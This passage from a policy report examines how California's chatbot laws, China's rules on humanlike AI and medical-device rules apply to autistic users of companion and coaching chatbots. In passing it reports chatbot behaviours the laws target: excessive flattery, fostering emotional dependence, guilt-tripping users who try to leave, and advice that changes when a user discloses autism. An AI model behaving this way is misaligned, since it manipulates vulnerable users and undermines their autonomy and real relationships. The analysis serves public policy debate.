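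The law requires little of operators when users are adults. They must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. They must also publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. People who are injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These rules give almost no protection to an autistic adult who feels unable to get through a day without the chatbot but knows it is a program and is not suicidal.

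On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is far more detailed but protects only under-18s. Operators that admit children will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
- claiming a special understanding of the child
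- expressing romantic interest
- discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult.

By default, children will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, with persistent memory and push notifications switched off. Only a parent can change these settings. The definition of memory excludes information needed to apply a user's preferences, so a chatbot could probably still remember that an autistic teenager wants literal answers.

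Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. It also deletes SB 243's specific rules for minors, and its text does not postpone that deletion. For six months, California therefore appears to have neither the old requirement to remind children every three hours to take a break nor the new limits.

Companies must assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, but emotional harm counts only if it would be severe for "a reasonable child". A company might conclude that it need not consider harm that only an autistic child would suffer. But the assessment must also cover unlawful discrimination, which could give companies a reason to check whether the chatbot's advice changes when a child mentions autism.

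Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, which could include many makers of companion apps, are exempt from the independent audits until 2032.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the shared definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so both laws probably cover some general assistants as well as companions. A coach limited to single exercises, like Noora, is probably not covered because it cannot sustain a relationship, but one that remembers the user and chats between exercises might be.

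Some adults could come under the children's rules, because an operator must either determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children. Under the second option, an adult who uses the chatbot to plan a working day could be cut off after an hour until the company knows they are over 18.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has gone further for adults. Its measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and education are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

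Providers must not make replacing social contact a goal of the service, or flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. When a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user prominently that AI produces the replies. Providers must also remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. They must let users leave without the chatbot trying to keep them, and announce a service's closure in advance if they can.

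These duties address several of the harms that autistic users describe, but some will be hard to carry out. Providers have to recognise dependence from conversations, and the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested missed every message about needing other people less. Providers must also ask for details such as a guardian or emergency contact, and alert that person if a user's life is at risk or the user faces a major financial loss. An alert could save a life, but a relative could also learn about conversations that an autistic adult had deliberately kept private.

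The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement alongside other government departments, which can also order a provider to stop offering a service. Where other laws set no penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (less than €30,000), and it applies only when someone's life or health has been harmed. A large company would have more to fear from an order to stop the service than from the fine.

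The measures have special rules for minors and older people but none for disabled people. They do encourage companies to expand into "support for people with special needs", as translated in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

The table shows which products each law is likely to cover.

| Law | Coaching chatbot | Companion | General assistant |
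|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 243 and Adam's Law | Probably not, if it offers only separate exercises | Yes | Probably, if it remembers users and can meet social needs |
| China's measures | Probably not, if it only teaches | Yes | Only if it provides continuing emotional interaction |

### When a practice tool is a medical device

Whether a practice tool counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. In the United States, software can be a device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or mitigate a disease or other condition. The EU's definition also includes products intended to alleviate or compensate for a disability. A program advertised as practice for job interviews would normally fall outside both definitions, but the same program would probably meet both if its maker claimed that it treated social communication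 difficulties in autism.

A company can therefore avoid much of the scrutiny Lord wants by calling its product a coach. That label may be honest, since many autistic people do not regard autism as something to treat. But users still need to know whether the exercises work.

Adam's Law also bars companion chatbots that admit children from trying to diagnose or treat a child's physical, mental or behavioural health unless they are designed to do so and the US Food and Drug Administration regulates them as medical devices. A coaching chatbot that builds relationships with users and claims to treat autistic teenagers would have to meet both conditions. In China, a humanlike AI service that provides healthcare must also follow the health authorities' rules.

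### Should the law protect autistic adults specifically?

From July 2027, companion chatbots in California will have to avoid encouraging users under 18 to rely on them for emotional support. The rule stops applying when a user turns 18, even though their social life may not have changed. Many young adults use these products. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) surveyed 1,160 people aged 18 to 24 in the UK and found that four in five had tried an AI companion and two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. The survey did not select participants for autism.

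Lawmakers disagree about how far to protect adults from their own choices. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese measures with the earlier laws in New York and California. It describes an American approach that lets users decide how close to get to a chatbot and bear the consequences, with legal intervention only in extreme cases such as suicide, and a Chinese approach that assumes users are vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships as well. A Just Security article argues that people of all ages are at risk and that the United States needs broader rules, ideally federal ones.

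Rules for all adults might still miss problems specific to autistic users. For example, a test with anonymous users would not have revealed how much disclosing autism changed the advice in the Virginia Tech audit. The legal paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Chinese measures for defining vulnerable groups too simply and proposes taking people's mental condition into account. That might help someone with severe depression, but it is a poor way to identify autistic people, many of whom have no mental illness.

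The case against special restrictions for autistic users is strong. No study has shown that autism itself makes chatbot use more harmful. To apply a special time limit, a company would have to know who was autistic, so users would have to disclose a diagnosis or let software guess whether they were autistic. People without a formal diagnosis would lose the protection, and those who had one might hide it to keep their access. A limit would be hardest on users who have nobody else to ask. It would also treat autistic adults as less able to decide for themselves, which disability-rights campaigners have opposed for decades.

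These objections apply much less to duties placed on companies. A ban on chatbot messages that make users feel guilty for leaving could protect every adult without anyone having to disclose a diagnosis, and Muldoon and Mullally's call to outlaw manipulative design would support it. Regulators could also require large providers to test their products with paid autistic volunteers and publish those results separately. Autistic people should help decide what counts as a failure in those tests. Wohn's interviewees disagreed sharply about the same advice, so a panel of two or three would not be enough.
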